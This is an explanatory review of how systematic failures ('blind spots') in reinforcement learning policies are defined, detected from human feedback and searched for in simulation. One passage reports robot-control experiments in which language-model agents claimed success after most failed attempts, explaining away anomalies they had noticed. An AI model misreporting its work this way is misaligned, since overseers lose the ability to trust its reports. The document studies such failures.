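# Finding the situations where a reinforcement learning policy systematically fails, and letting a human or a second system act there

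## What a systematic failure is, and why the agent does not notice it

In reinforcement learning, a blind spot is a set of situations in which a trained agent repeatedly makes the same kind of serious error. The agent can fail every time one of these situations comes up and still earn an excellent average score, because they are rare in use or absent from its tests. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) defined the problem formally and proposed using human help to find blind spots, so that the agent could ask for assistance in those situations instead of acting alone.

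Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets back a number, the reward, which scores the immediate result. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, writes the total from time t onward, known as the return, as

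G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Q*(s, a) is the expected return if it follows the best possible policy after that action instead. The difference between Q* for the best action and Q* for the chosen action is therefore the expected long-run return lost through an error.

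The state is the true situation, and the observation is the part of it that the agent can perceive or has learned to use. The problem is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the two are the same, and a partially observable one (POMDP) if the observation leaves something out. In the survey's example, an agent in a maze sees a door through its camera. Many places in the maze could produce that picture, and each may require a different action. This difficulty is called perceptual aliasing.

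Ramakrishnan and her colleagues illustrate the problem with a self-driving car trained in a simulator with ordinary traffic but no emergency vehicles. When an ambulance approaches on a real road, the car keeps driving instead of pulling over. The longer journal version, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan et al., 2020), treats the simulator as an MDP and the real world as a POMDP, in which an ambulance and a big white car give the agent the same observation. More practice in the simulator cannot help, because nothing there depends on the feature that distinguishes the two.

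### Two situations that look alike

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large white vehicle often comes up behind the car, and that in 0.5% of cases it is an ambulance on call. Driving on carries a penalty of 100 when there is an ambulance, and pulling over carries a penalty of 1 when there is none. The car can also ask someone who can see whether there is an ambulance, which carries a penalty of 0.2 and always leads to the right action. Each case is a single decision, so the Q-values are these penalties with a minus sign.

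| Action | No ambulance (99.5%) | Ambulance (0.5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | −100 | −0.5 |
| Pull over | −1 | 0 | −0.995 |
| Ask | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Without a helper, driving on is the best policy available, even though it is wrong whenever there is an ambulance. Choosing at random between driving on and pulling over is no improvement, because the average falls between −0.5 (always driving on) and −0.995 (always pulling over). Even an agent given the exact odds would drive on unless ambulances made up more than one case in 101. Asking becomes worthwhile at a much lower rate, one case in 500.

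Training gave the simulator-trained agent no reason to ask. Its training data contained no ambulances, driving on carried no penalty, and asking a question would have reduced the reward by 0.2 without any benefit. Training to maximize reward would therefore have removed any tendency to ask.

The loss can be large even in a toy problem. In one of the 2018 experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained an agent to fly a bird through gaps between pipes, then moved it to a version of the game in which some pipes were copper. The agent could not observe the material, and it lost 100 points for flying high near a copper pipe. The policy scored about −319 on its own, compared with 12.7 when a simulated expert chose every action.

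*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a paper about teams of language-model agents, proves that a policy that always acts validly exists if and only if, for each observation, all the states that could produce it share at least one valid action. If k states produce the same observation and no two of them share a valid action, the best randomized policy succeeds with probability 1/k. Heng also tested a language model on 40 tasks in which it had to work out the current value of a shared setting after several teams had changed it. The model solved all 40 when the log included the last change. With that entry hidden, it solved between 12 and 17, where guessing would give about 13, and longer reasoning, voting and division into roles made no significant difference. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought the score back to 40.

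An agent can sometimes use memory to distinguish states that look the same. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), which covers settings with several learning agents, points out that an agent unable to tell two states apart cannot act optimally even if it knows the optimal policy perfectly. The paper also describes agents that track their past observations to narrow down the current state. This works only if some earlier observation differed, for example if the agent heard a siren a minute ago in one case but not the other.

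### Two definitions of a blind spot

Both formal definitions depend on how much loss one is willing to tolerate. In the 2018 version, a function A(s, a) equals 0 if action a is acceptable in the true state s and 1 if it is not. For the experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues counted an action as acceptable if its Q-value fell short of the best one by less than a margin δ. An observation o is then a blind spot of the policy π if

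A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one real state s that produces o.

δ is a cut-off chosen from a ranking of all possible errors by size. A strict judge accepted only the best action, while a lenient one, in one of the two test games, accepted every action whose error was below the 95th percentile. The same policy therefore has more blind spots under the strict judge than under the lenient one.

A year later, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, defined a blind spot as a region of true states. Leaving out some notation, a state s in that region satisfies

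Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, π(s)) > ε

where π* is the best policy and ε is again a margin. The errors must also form clusters that trace back to features missing from the agent's representation.

The 2018 and 2019 definitions label different things as blind spots. Suppose an agent has 2,000 encounters with large white vehicles, ten of which are ambulances, and the margin is 2. Under the 2018 definition, the observation "large white vehicle" is a blind spot, and it covers all 2,000 encounters. A predictor that uses only the agent's observation must then raise an alarm at every large white vehicle or at none. Under the 2019 definition, only the ten encounters with ambulances belong to the blind spot.

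The 2018 and 2019 settings also assume different causes. In the 2018 setting, the agent lacks the relevant feature altogether. Matheson's MIT News article, *Identifying Artificial Intelligence "Blind Spots"* (2019), describes a car without the sensors to tell an ambulance from a large white car. In the 2019 setting, the agent can perceive the relevant features but has learned to ignore them because they never mattered in simulation. A second model can therefore learn to use them, and retraining the agent is at least conceivable.

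The 2018 definition also does not depend on frequency. One ambulance among a million white vans is enough to make the observation a blind spot, and whether asking is worth the burden is a separate question. A policy without blind spots can still perform poorly. With a margin of 2, a car that pulled over for every large white vehicle would have no blind spot here, because pulling over never loses more than 1, whether or not there is an ambulance. Yet it would do about twice as badly on average as the car that drove on. With a margin of 0.5, always pulling over and always driving on each have a blind spot.

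### Random error, novelty and low confidence

An agent would probably not repeat a random error. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic failures in robots. A "slip", such as a missed grasp, usually goes away on a second try, while a "trap" comes from the policy itself and makes the same approach fail each time. The paper's benchmark has 40 simulated tabletop tasks with hidden traps. Most of the systems tested were general-purpose language models that steer a robot arm through commands, not policies trained by reinforcement learning on the tasks.

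On tasks that allowed a fresh start, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 45% of first attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 44%. Allowing up to two more attempts with no memory of the earlier failure raised the success rates to 62% and 58%, so some of the failures were chance errors. When the agents kept their memory between attempts, the rates were 86% and 79%. In a separate test on tasks with hidden geometry or physics, new agents that knew only that the previous attempt had failed repeated the same flawed choice, such as never taking a transparent lid off a box.

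A novelty detector measures how far a new input lies from the training data. It can raise false alarms about blind spots and also miss real ones. Suppose the trees in the simulator were green and the real ones are red. The detector would flag every real scene, although the color of trees has no bearing on how to drive. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expected such methods to have low precision because of distracting features like this. The detector would miss the ambulance if it and the white car produced identical observations, because the ambulance would then score as no more novel than any other large white vehicle.

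Low confidence, perhaps the most natural warning sign, may not appear when an agent fails, because the agent's confidence reflects its training experience. After thousands of simulated encounters in which driving on past a large white vehicle was correct, we should expect the agent to be highly confident in driving on. Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued in 2020 that this makes uncertainty estimates misleading when the representation is incomplete, because the agent is then highly confident and wrong.

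In the robot experiments, agents also missed failures when they had evidence of trouble. On two tasks with visually subtle failures, the agents reported success after 85% of failed attempts. Xie and colleagues found that in 69% of the false reports by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the agent had noted an anomaly in its reasoning log and then explained it as normal. In one run, the arm repeatedly stopped short while lowering a cube into a box with a transparent lid. Opus 5.5 mistook the lid for the floor of the box, released the cube and reported the placement as verified. Telling it to check every goal condition raised its success rate from 0% to 13%, while telling it the cause raised the rate to 88%.

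### Other sources of systematic failure

Missing features are only one cause. The chapter on failure modes in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists failures of observation alongside simulator bugs, badly chosen rewards and overfitting to a single scenario.

- **Rare states.** *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes policies for a planning problem that failed on instances larger than those in training, apparently because training had sampled dead-end states too seldom.
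- **Changed dynamics.** An action can have a different effect from the one it had in training, as when an object in the robot benchmark has an unexpected weight distribution or a slippery surface.
- **A wrong goal learned in training.** In a case recounted in *Institutional AI* (2026), game-playing agents skillfully made their way to the end of the level and ignored the coin they should have collected, once the testers placed it at random.
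- **An adversary.** *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites programs that won more than 97% of their games against the Go system KataGo although amateurs beat them easily, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that none of three defenses withstood newly trained attackers.

The wrong-goal case, usually called goal misgeneralization, is hard to spot because the agent still behaves competently. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes it to a proxy goal that rewards much the same behavior as the intended goal during training but not afterwards. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes and then offered them unfamiliar pairs of objects. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object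 correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Because the agents' choices were this predictable outside training, erratic movement would be a poor sign of goal misgeneralization.

### How to measure a predictor of failures

Much of the work on blind spots produces a failure predictor, a model that scores how likely the policy is to fail in each situation. An alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of failures that set off an alarm. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

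In this version of the earlier example, with 2,000 encounters that include ten ambulances, the car has a microphone that picks up some sirens. The table compares a high and a low alarm threshold with the two extremes. Each alarm leads to a question, which carries a penalty of 0.2, and each missed ambulance carries a penalty of 100.

| Threshold | Ambulances caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
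|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0 | 1,000 |
| High | 8 | 80 | 9% | 80% | 0.16 | 218 |
| Low | 9 | 400 | 2% | 90% | 0.04 | 182 |
| Always ask | 10 | 1,990 | 0.5% | 100% | 0.01 | 400 |

Accuracy is useless here, since a predictor that never raises an alarm is right 99.5% of the time. F1 is better, but it still ranks the high threshold above the low one, even though the low one does less harm overall. This is because F1 weights precision and recall equally, while in this example a missed ambulance is as bad as 500 questions.

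AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.91, which is high even though at least 90% of the predictor's alarms are false. If half of the 2,000 vehicles were ambulances and the detection rates stayed the same, AUROC would still be 0.91, but precision at the high threshold would rise from 9% to 95%.

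Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, make the same point with a smaller example, in which precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33 as positives become rarer while accuracy and recall both stay at 0.6. They recommend plotting precision against recall when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that the area under that curve is not generally the better measure in such cases, although many researchers have concluded that it is. The precision-recall area rises most when errors among the highest-scored cases are corrected, while AUROC rises equally for every correction. If a missed failure does far more harm than a false alarm, the most important corrections are among the failures with low scores, and those corrections raise the precision-recall area least.

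## Learning a map of blind spots from human feedback

An agent that lacks a feature cannot find the resulting blind spots alone, but a helper who sees the whole situation can point them out. In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues introduced a method that turns this feedback into a map, which gives each of the agent's observations a probability of being a blind spot. The helper first labels the agent's actions in a limited number of situations. An algorithm then combines the labels for each observation into one label, and a classifier extends the results to observations that nobody labeled. The agent asks for help when the probability exceeds a threshold and otherwise follows its unchanged policy.

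### Two kinds of misleading label

A helper can give this feedback through corrections or demonstrations. With corrections, the agent acts while the helper watches and steps in whenever the agent is about to do something unacceptable. Each interruption counts as an "unacceptable" label, and not interrupting counts as "acceptable". With demonstrations, the helper performs the task, and the agent compares each of the helper's actions with the one it would have chosen. A match counts as "acceptable" and a mismatch as "unacceptable".

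Both kinds of label can mislead, because the helper judges the real state but the agent can only store the label under its own observation. If a car can't tell an ambulance from a white van, driving past nine vans and one ambulance gives it nine "acceptable" labels and one "unacceptable" label for the same observation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this state representation noise. Under the 2018 definition, one true "unacceptable" label is enough to prove that an observation is a blind spot, but an observation with only "acceptable" labels may still be one, because the bad case may not have come up yet.

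Demonstrations also produce false alarms, which the paper calls action mismatch noise. If the helper brakes early for a red light and the agent would have braked a little later, both choices may be fine, but the agent records its own as unacceptable. The more lenient the helper's standard, the more of these mismatches are harmless. The helper can remove these false alarms by reviewing the mismatches afterwards and saying which of the agent's choices would have been acceptable.

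The experiments compared corrections, raw demonstrations and reviewed demonstrations with two artificial kinds of feedback, in which a program picked real states at random and the helper either judged the agent's action or showed its own. People would not normally give feedback on randomly chosen states, but including these conditions shows how much the results depend on which states the labels cover.

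### Combining contradictory labels

A majority vote would classify the white vehicle as safe, since nine of its ten labels are "acceptable". Matheson uses the same proportion to explain why the researchers needed another method. They chose the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which dates from 1979 and is common in crowdsourcing, where several people label the same item and disagree. It estimates the share of observations that are blind spots (the prior) and how often blind spots and safe observations each receive an "unacceptable" label (the confusion matrix).

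Suppose that 20% of observations are blind spots, that a blind spot yields an "unacceptable" label 30% of the time, and that a safe observation never does. After n labels, all of them "acceptable", Bayes' rule gives

P(blind spot) = 0.2 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.2 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.8)

With five labels this is 0.034 / 0.834, or about 4%. A single "unacceptable" label shows that the observation is unsafe, because a safe observation cannot receive that label.

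Suppose safe observations also yield false alarms 10% of the time, as they might with raw demonstrations. One "unacceptable" label in five has a weight of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 0.014 if the observation is a blind spot and 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.052 if it is safe. The observation then has only about a 22% chance of being a blind spot.

| "Unacceptable" labels out of five | Blind spot probability, no false alarms | Blind spot probability, 10% false alarms |
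|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 7% |
| 1 | 100% | 22% |
| 2 | 100% | 51% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% |

The algorithm is not given the 20% and 30% rates, so it estimates them by expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating the rates from the current verdicts and recomputing the verdicts from the rates. In an example with 1,000 observations, five labels each and no false alarms, 834 observations have only "acceptable" labels, and the other 166 have 300 "unacceptable" labels in total.

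The algorithm starts by treating each observation's share of "unacceptable" labels as its probability of being a blind spot, which gives an average of 6%. In the next step, all 166 observations with at least one "unacceptable" label become certain blind spots. If these were the only blind spots, about 36% of the labels on blind spots would be "unacceptable", and at that rate some other blind spots should have received five "acceptable" labels by chance. Accounting for them raises the estimated share of blind spots to about 20% and lowers the rate of "unacceptable" labels to about 30%. This implies about 33 undetected blind spots among the 834 observations with only "acceptable" labels.

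Ramakrishnan and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate at zero for corrections and reviewed demonstrations, as in this example. For raw demonstrations, the algorithm must also estimate that rate, and it has no verified answers to check the estimate against.

The calculation multiplies probabilities as if each label were separate evidence. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of such methods, identifies the independence of labels given the true class as the key assumption of the Dawid-Skene model. Ten labels from one minute beside the same van would violate this assumption because they all concern one vehicle.

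The method also uses a single rate for all blind spots, which is a problem for the rarest dangers. If only 0.5% of large white vehicles are ambulances, five "acceptable" labels should lower the probability of a blind spot from 20% to just 19.6%, and it would take about 356 to lower it to 4%. An algorithm that had learned the 30% rate from more common dangers would reach 4% after only five labels.

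### From labeled observations to a map

Ramakrishnan and colleagues next trained a random forest, a classifier that averages the votes of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. It predicts from the agent's own observation whether the agent is in a blind spot, and verdicts with higher confidence count for more in training. To keep the classifier from labeling every observation safe, they oversampled the rare blind spots, repeating those examples until the two classes were equally common.

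Oversampling makes blind spots look more common than they are, so the method corrects the threshold afterwards. It sets aside 30% of the data before the final training and picks the threshold that flags the expected share of those observations. For example, if the Dawid-Skene estimate of the prior is 20% and the held-out set has 300 observations, the chosen threshold flags about 60 of them. This is called calibration in the papers, although it changes only the threshold and not the classifier's scores.

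The rule is designed to produce the right number of alarms, regardless of how harmful a missed blind spot or an unnecessary question would be. Any error in the prior also affects the number of alarms. If the prior is too low, the agent asks too rarely, even if the classifier ranks the observations perfectly.

### Two games with a hidden danger

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on reinforcement learning agents in simplified video games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and observes its own position and that of a falling fruit. All fruit was good in training, so the agent learned to move under it. In the version that stood in for the real world, some of the fruit on the right was bad, but the agent could not see which kind was falling. It received a higher reward for moving away from bad fruit and a penalty of 100 for being directly underneath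 it.

The other game was FlappyBird, with the copper pipes described earlier. In training, the agent earned a small bonus for flying high before swooping down to a gap. Near the ground, copper pipes let a dangerous wind through, so the bird should approach them at low altitude.

The helper in both games was a program that knew the best action in every real state and applied either the strict standard (only that action is acceptable) or the lenient one. The table gives F1 scores for Catcher, first for labeled observations and then for unlabeled ones.

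| Feedback | Strict, labeled | Strict, unlabeled | Lenient, labeled | Lenient, unlabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, agent's action judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, actions compared | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Raw demonstrations | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

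With a strict helper, comparing actions on random states gave an F1 score of 0.997, while comparing them during demonstrations gave 0.487. The labels meant the same thing in both cases, and only the source of the data differed. A good player moves away from bad fruit early, so the demonstrations contained almost no data from the area beneath it, where the agent would go if left alone.

Corrections from a strict helper were no better, because it interrupted the agent at the first departure from the best action, which kept the agent on much the same path. A lenient helper let the agent get closer to the bad fruit before stepping in, so the labels came from the relevant states. With these corrections, F1 on labeled observations rose to 0.636, three times the score for raw demonstrations.

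Reviewing the demonstrations corrected false labels but made the lenient result worse. Most of the mismatches were harmless, so very few "unacceptable" labels remained, and blind spots seemed rarer than they were.

The benefit of the aggregation step also depended on the data. Dawid-Skene did much better on random states than either a majority vote or a classifier trained on all the raw labels, but it did no better than the majority vote on demonstrations from a lenient helper.

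### What the agent gained by asking

In a further test, the agent played with the map switched on. Whenever the map flagged an observation, the helper supplied the best action, and the agent then went back to its own policy. These are the FlappyBird results with a lenient helper:

| Source of the map | Reward | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| None, never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −373 | 5% |
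| Raw demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| None, always asks | 12.7 | 100% |

With corrections, the agent closed 58% of the score gap between never asking and always asking, while asking on one step in seven. That is a large gain for the number of questions, but its score of −125 is still bad in a game where the helper earned 12.7.

The map learned from reviewed demonstrations led to a worse score than having no map. The helper flew low from the start, and the review showed that the agent's own choices at that stage would have been acceptable. The agent therefore climbed without asking for help and ended up in the danger zone, which the helper had never entered. This explains a poor score, but not one below the −316 scored without a map. A little help may have kept the bird in the game long enough to collect more penalties, or the difference may be chance, since Ramakrishnan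 and colleagues give no error margins for these scores.

Raw demonstrations had the opposite effect in Catcher. The map learned from them was inaccurate, but it flagged every mismatch, including harmless ones far from the bad fruit. The agent therefore asked for help while it was still far away, and the helper steered it farther off, so it seldom reached the places the map had no data on. After the review, the map no longer flagged those harmless mismatches, and the agent moved toward the fruit without asking for help.

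### Better labels, lower reward

The tests above assumed that the helper demonstrated only the best actions and that the agent had learned the best policy for its simulator. In the 2020 journal version, Ramakrishnan and colleagues dropped these assumptions one at a time. The "varied" helper chose at random among acceptable actions, and the "undertrained" agent had stopped training early. The results are for Catcher, with 50,000 labels from raw demonstrations.

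| Helper | Agent | Accuracy of combined labels | F1, labeled observations | Reward | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best actions | Fully trained | 48% | 0.13 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Varied | Fully trained | 93% | 0.63 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Best actions | Undertrained | 39% | 0.33 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Varied | Undertrained | 94% | 0.48 | 17.7 | 9% |

When the agent was fully trained, switching to the varied helper raised the accuracy of the combined labels from 48% to 93%, but the reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7.

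The accuracy rose because the safe observations became more alike. A helper that always played the best action never disagreed with the agent on the left of the screen, where all fruit was good, but on the right it sometimes disagreed even where the agent's choice was harmless. Dawid-Skene, which sorts observations into two groups, separated those with no mismatches from all the others and so labeled many safe ones as blind spots. The varied helper sometimes disagreed with the agent on both sides of the screen. This gave safe observations a fairly uniform, low rate of mismatches, which made real blind spots easier to distinguish.

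The reward fell because the algorithm now underestimated how common blind spots were. It therefore set a higher threshold, and the agent asked for help about half as often. The classifier itself had improved, with its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, rising from 0.6 to 0.96. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues supplied the true prior, the agent with the varied helper earned much more reward than the agent with the best-action helper. The true prior would be unknown in practice, so they also tried using a third of the labels for best-action demonstrations, to get a cautious prior, and the rest for varied ones. That gave a much higher reward than varied demonstrations alone.

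Undertraining raised the reward for two reasons, but neither makes it desirable. The agent disagreed with the helper so often that the map flagged about half of all steps. The agent was also worse at moving under fruit, which helps when the fruit is bad.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude in their abstract that relaxing the two assumptions helped their models. Label recovery was indeed best with both relaxed, but the reward in that case was 17.7, well below the original 44.9.

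Known answers might prevent the algorithm from separating the wrong groups. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid-Skene to combine the labels of two language models, but set its starting estimates from 400 human-labeled items. A few hundred observations with verified verdicts could serve the same purpose here, though to verify that an observation is safe, someone would have to examine many real states behind it.

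### Labels for places nobody visited

Corrections also leave a gap in the data, because the helper stops the agent before it gets deep into danger and the agent never receives labels from there. If a later game begins close to a bad fruit, the map has no data about that situation. In Catcher, letting the agent run uncorrected while the helper only took notes produced a much better map, but doing the same with a real car would mean letting accidents happen.

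The 2020 paper's solution is to predict where the agent would have gone, using the corrections data to estimate how the agent's observation changes after each action. The system then copies every "unacceptable" label a few steps forward along the predicted path. In Catcher, this matched the reward from the uncorrected runs without the danger. In FlappyBird, it brought the reward closer to the reward from always asking. However, some copied labels fall on safe observations, which makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

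A more recent experiment with real people used the same idea to train a policy instead of a map. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) taught a simulated car by imitation. A human supervisor saw a forecast of the car's path and took over if it looked dangerous. The system then recorded the supervisor's action as better than the car's, both at that moment and in the next few predicted states. After 10,000 steps, the car completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best other method.

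In a version with a simulated supervisor, removing the comparisons in predicted states cut the success rate from 81% to 42%, so much of the gain came from spreading labels to those states. Success peaked at a horizon of four steps and declined with longer ones, because the right correction now may be wrong a second later. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this trade-off, since a longer horizon covers more of the states the agent will visit but also increases the error in the labels.

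Ramakrishnan and colleagues addressed the limits of demonstrations by adding corrections. They kept 250 demonstration labels in Catcher and 1,000 in FlappyBird, then added increasing numbers of corrections, with forward copying. Reward improved in both games, and F1 on labeled observations rose considerably in Catcher. Because the number of demonstrations stayed fixed, the total number of labels grew, which may explain some of the improvement. But the corrections covered states near the bad fruit, which more demonstrations of the same kind would not have covered.

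### Whether the hidden danger leaves a visible trace

The method assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent can perceive. For example, an agent that cannot recognize an ambulance can still learn to be careful around large white vehicles.

With enough labels, the agent could in principle list every blind spot one by one. The assumed correlation lets the classifier skip most of that work by generalizing from labeled observations to similar ones. The map's usefulness also depends on this correlation. If an ambulance could look like any kind of vehicle to the agent, a correct map would flag every vehicle, and an agent following it would in effect ask for help all the time.

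The correlation was built into both games. In one game, bad fruit fell only on the right, and the agent could see where the fruit was. In the other, the dangerous copper pipes were close to the ground, and the agent could see the height of each pipe. A simple rule about position therefore covers much of what the map had to learn.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues did not vary the strength of this link, for example by letting bad fruit fall anywhere. The near-perfect scores on random states therefore show that the method can find a pattern when one exists, but not how often real dangers follow such a pattern. The state descriptions were also very small, with three numbers in Catcher and five in FlappyBird, so the same observation recurred and received several labels. Camera images almost never repeat exactly. The 2020 paper suggests grouping similar observations before combining their labels, but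 does not test this.

### Labels from real people

All the labels in the 2018 and 2020 experiments came from the simulated helper, which never missed a mistake, reacted late or changed its standards, and had no blind spots. Ramakrishnan and colleagues list tests with real users as future work. They expect delayed reactions to be a particular problem, because a late correction could label the wrong action as a mistake.

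One way to deal with the delay is to label the states just before a person steps in as failures. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) does this for robot policies trained by imitation, and trains a classifier on the labeled states. The classifier also receives the history of states and actions, so it could distinguish situations that look the same now but looked different earlier.

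In practice, people also intervene for reasons other than errors. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with a language-model agent. The participants stepped in to correct mistakes, but also to enforce preferences they had not mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste, and to handle pages that were difficult for the agent. Because an earlier attempt had failed, some took control before anything had gone wrong in the current one.

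Guo and colleagues also found four styles of supervision. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened, while "takeover" users stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves. For a map of blind spots, a hands-off user's lack of intervention is therefore weak evidence that an action was acceptable, and a takeover is weak evidence of an error.

The web agents were not trained on tasks like the games, but the same ambiguity would undermine the rule that a safe observation never receives an "unacceptable" label. Under that rule, a single takeover prompted by personal preference would cause a safe observation to be classified as a blind spot with certainty. In the worked example, allowing for false alarms in 10% of cases reduced the probability to 22%. Dawid-Skene can estimate a separate error rate for each labeler, as it does in crowdsourcing, which would be a natural way to handle different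 styles of supervision. The 2018 and 2020 experiments used only one simulated helper at a time and one set of error rates.

### Finding out which feature is missing

A map shows where an agent fails, but not why. The doctoral thesis *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration* (Ramakrishnan, 2019) treated the cause as a separate problem and focused on human errors. A later paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021), extended the approach to artificial agents. It presented the Generative Error Model, which uses the actions of a person or artificial agent to estimate which features they cannot perceive and how often they slip. The distinction matters because a missing feature calls for a new sensor or indicator, while slips call for training or reminders.

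In the model, some features of the true state are hidden from the actor, who makes assumptions about them, for example that an object is green. The actor then takes the best action for that imagined state or, with a probability called the noise level, a random action. Applying Bayes' rule to a record of real actions gives a probability for every combination of hidden features and noise level.

As a simplified example, suppose an agent should collect green objects and avoid red ones, and one of its four possible moves leads toward the object. If the agent moves at random 10% of the time, it will move toward a red object 2.5% of the time if it can see color, and 92.5% of the time if it is color-blind and assumes everything is green. Each such move multiplies the odds that the agent is color-blind by 37. If the agent moves at random 40% of the time, the percentages are 10% and 70%, and each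 move multiplies the odds by only 7. Repeating the same error is strong evidence that an agent is missing a feature, but the evidence is weaker if the agent often moves at random.

The first experiment used a reinforcement learning agent of this kind on a 10 × 10 grid, with 10% random actions. After observing 100 actions, the model assigned a 70% probability to the correct answer, that the agent could see the distance to the object but not its color. It estimated the noise poorly, with 40% as the most likely level instead of 10%. Including noise in the model was still useful. When the agent acted at random 30% of the time, a version with the noise fixed at 1% attributed the resulting errors to additional blind spots.

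In the second experiment, the actors were people who memorized three recipes and then prepared 25 dishes in a mock kitchen where the salt and sugar looked identical. About 24% of all actions were errors; 7% involved the salt or sugar, and 17% had other causes, such as forgetting an ingredient. The model had to identify which of 14 ingredient locations each person could not read correctly. It could name at most three, which left 470 possible answers. Its first choice was the exact pair about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing.

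The observer needs much more information than a helper who gives corrections. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the observer knows all the relevant features and the best action in every state. The observer's answers cannot include a feature missing from their list. The paper gives a suitable case, in which an AI pilot has a limited view of its training simulator while a person can see everything in it.

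## Searching for failures in simulation before deployment

Human feedback can only reveal a blind spot if a helper is there when the agent goes wrong. Crashes do no harm in a simulator, and trials are cheap, so developers can look for failures before anyone uses the agent. However, testing it on randomly chosen situations seldom turns up rare failures. If one episode in 100,000 fails, the probability that 10,000 random tests all succeed is

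(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

Suppose an agent fails once in every 100,000 episodes on average, and its developers test it on 10,000. They have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. At 95% confidence, that result only rules out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate. They would need about 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 10 million to estimate the rate with a standard error of 10% of its true value. A deployed agent that handled a million episodes a day would fail about ten times a day.

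Random testing is equally slow at finding failures whether they are slips or come from a blind spot. But if the agent always fails in a situation that occurs once in 100,000 episodes, a tester who starts an episode in that situation will see the failure on the first attempt. Search methods try to find such situations without running through all the others.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three goals: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A method that works well for one goal can be useless for another. For example, if testers choose scenarios because they look dangerous, the share of tests that fail does not show how often the agent would fail in ordinary use.

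### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, wanted to find failures quickly and estimate how common they are. They tested reinforcement learning agents in simulated driving and on a simulated humanoid body. Their method uses a failure predictor to score starting situations. The predictor needs examples of failures to learn from, and a well-trained agent provides hardly any. They therefore trained the predictor on weaker versions of the agent, which fail much more often, partly using data already collected during the agent's training.

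To find a failure, the tester samples many possible starting situations, scores them with the predictor, and runs the final agent on those with the highest scores. This took 198 times fewer episodes than random testing in one domain and 3,100 times fewer in the other. In an article about this and a related method, DeepMind (2019) reported that failures that would have taken days to find, or gone unnoticed, could be found in minutes.

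To estimate the failure rate, the tester needs to correct for having chosen dangerous situations too often. Importance sampling does this by weighting each result:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × cᵢ

Here n is the number of tests, p(x) is the probability of situation x in ordinary use, q(x) is the probability that the tester picks it, and c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

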